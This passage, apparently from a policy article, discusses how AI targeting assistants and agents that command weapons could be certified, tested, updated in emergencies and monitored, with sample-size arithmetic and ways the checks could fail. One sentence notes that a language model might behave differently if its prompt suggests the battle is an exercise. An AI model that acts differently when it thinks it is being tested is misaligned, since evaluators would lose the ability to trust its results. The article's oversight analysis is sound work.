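Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would do something similar for AI agents in general. Other software could read an agent's certificate to check the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate. A weapon could therefore reject commands from any agent certified for more autonomy than the weapon's own approval allows.

To obtain a certificate, a developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent does not exceed a certain level of autonomy. The body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. If a change invalidated the certificate, the developer would have to apply again, though renewal could be faster for minor updates.

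Feng and colleagues suggest that the issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit such as the AI evaluation group METR, or a company. For a secret weapon, the issuer would need security clearances and enough independence to refuse. The Pentagon's operational testing office would be an obvious candidate if it had the staff.

In the proposed test, the agent first attempts tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a required success rate, testers repeat the tasks with increasing human help until it does. An agent that succeeds alone receives the highest autonomy level, and one that needs only human approval receives the next highest.

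This could give a dangerously wrong answer for a weapon. An assistant might choose the right target only 60 percent of the time on its own, but 95 percent of the time when an operator approves or rejects its choices. If the required rate is 90 percent, the test puts it at the "approver" level because it needs approvals to perform well, even though it can fire without them. The issuer's other checks might catch the problem, but inspecting the code would be more direct. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, though they point out that it doesn't capture how people and agents interact.

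A certificate that sets only a maximum level of autonomy would also miss Version E, because the assistant has less autonomy than the certificate allows. For weapons, the certificate would need to list both the maximum and the functions that must keep working.

### How many tests are enough?

The 299 clean trials needed to show an error rate below 1 percent are one case of a general rule. If the assistant makes a certain kind of mistake with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, testers set this chance equal to 0.05:

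(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need roughly 4,700 trials in total.

Comparing two versions takes a different calculation. If the old version is wrong at a rate *p*₁ and the new one at a rate *p*₂, the number of trials for each version is about

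*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, counting changes in either direction, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent requires about 2,300 trials of each version.

Even a test of that size would miss one in five updates that doubled the error rate. It would also flag about 5 percent of harmless updates, or three a year for a program that made five harmless changes a month. About half of those false alarms would wrongly suggest that the assistant had improved.

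Testers can save work by running both versions on the same scenes. If the new version repeated all the old one's mistakes and added as many new ones, about 800 scenes would be enough. Randomness in the models' answers would raise that number.

Finding enough independent scenes is much harder than finding the time to test them. A computer can run thousands of scenes overnight, and one operator who spends 15 seconds on each target can get through 2,300 in less than ten hours. But suppose testers have 3,000 images from 100 flights, 30 from each, and mistakes within a flight have a correlation of 0.2. The images are then equivalent to about 3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 440 independent trials. If the assistant makes no mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.7 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

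### Why simulated trials may mislead

Testers can simulate as many scenes as they want, but more scenes do not correct for something the simulator leaves out. Suppose 1 percent of real scenes contain a bus under a camouflage net, and the assistant mistakes half of these buses for launchers. If the simulator has no such buses, the assistant could pass a million simulated trials and still be wrong in 5 of every 1,000 real scenes.

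Small differences between simulated and real images may matter more than they appear to. The Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment warns that machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small variations in their input. A language model might also behave differently if something in its prompt suggests that the battle is an exercise.

Pentagon policy requires officials to accredit each simulation for a specific intended use, according to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook. A simulator accredited for testing how well the assistant recognizes launchers may therefore be unsuitable for testing a new tasking tool. If a software change requires a new simulator, or new accreditation for an existing one, testing the change could take much longer than making it.

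The Department of Defense's test manual also requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and to record the hardware and software behind simulated environments. Without that record, testers might attribute a difference to a new model when an updated simulator caused it.

Simulation is most useful for finding failures. If the assistant attacks a simulated bus, engineers can investigate why, but if it passes, they still need live trials to find out whether the simulator predicts real behavior. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, acknowledged in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the department "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updates.

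### Urgent edits in combat

A unit under attack can't wait 94 days for a control board. The Department of Defense's engineering change form has an emergency category for changes where a delay of more than, for example, 24 hours would seriously compromise national security. The category also covers repairs to hazardous conditions, but then the military usually takes the equipment out of service until someone fixes it.

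A designated commander could have an emergency key that approves an edit to agent software for 72 hours after a short test. Running 300 simulated scenes at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes. If the software made no errors, that would suggest an error rate below 1 percent, at least in situations the simulator represents well. The full test would continue while the unit used the edited software.

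The emergency key would not work for a new route to a weapon or the removal of an approval step. Those changes would still need the senior review or a waiver from the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Commanders could reasonably object that removing an approval step may be the change they need most, because jamming can cut the link to the operator who is supposed to approve each strike. Officials could reduce the problem by reviewing an autonomous mode in peacetime and leaving it locked until a commander needed it. A real drawback of the rule is that if nobody had foreseen the need, the unit would have to fight without that mode while it waited for a decision.

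Emergency approvals also tend to become permanent if people can renew them indefinitely. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center limits a variance, which is permission to depart from an approved baseline, to a certain number of units or period of time, and the baseline itself stays the same. Under a similar rule, a commander could renew an emergency edit once, after which testers would have to approve it or the unit would have to remove it.

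### Models on a vendor's servers

If a model runs on a vendor's servers, the program office doesn't have a copy to hash. It has to rely on the vendor to keep the version fixed, even though the June memorandum restricts vendors' changes.

The office could send the same test questions every day and look for different answers. If an update changed 2 percent of the assistant's answers, asking 150 questions would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one changed answer. But language models often vary their answers even without an update, so the office would need to know how much variation was normal. It would also learn about the change only after the new model was in use.

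Any assistant that can send orders to a weapon is much safer as a locked copy on a military network. The military can calculate the copy's hash and decide when to install an update, but it still might not know what the vendor changed in the new version. The Department of Defense's manual tells testers to seek contracts that give them access to training data and trained models, but the manual does not apply to generative AI. Program offices would have to negotiate this access themselves or depend more heavily on tests of the finished product.

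### Classified prompts

A targeting prompt may reveal what a military plans to attack or how it recognizes an enemy's weapons. Recording every version of the prompt gives spies more to steal, and some of the people who maintain the assistant may not have clearance to read it.

Reviewers can compare hashes to detect that a prompt has changed without seeing its text. If the prompt is short or predictable, an enemy might guess the wording and check the guess against the hash. Adding a secret random number to the prompt before calculating the hash prevents this. Someone with the right clearance must still read the edit, because the hash doesn't reveal whether it adds hospitals to the target list or corrects a typo.

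The Navy's aviation command already applies its configuration rules to all programs, classified or not, but it can authorize classified programs to process changes outside the usual software (NAVAIR, 2016). A weapon program could likewise keep the full prompts and test results on a classified network and send only signed approvals to the weapon.

That network would need its own tools for signing, testing and comparing configurations. The Marine Corps told GAO that the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, so a lack of tools may be a bigger practical obstacle than the secrecy of the prompts.
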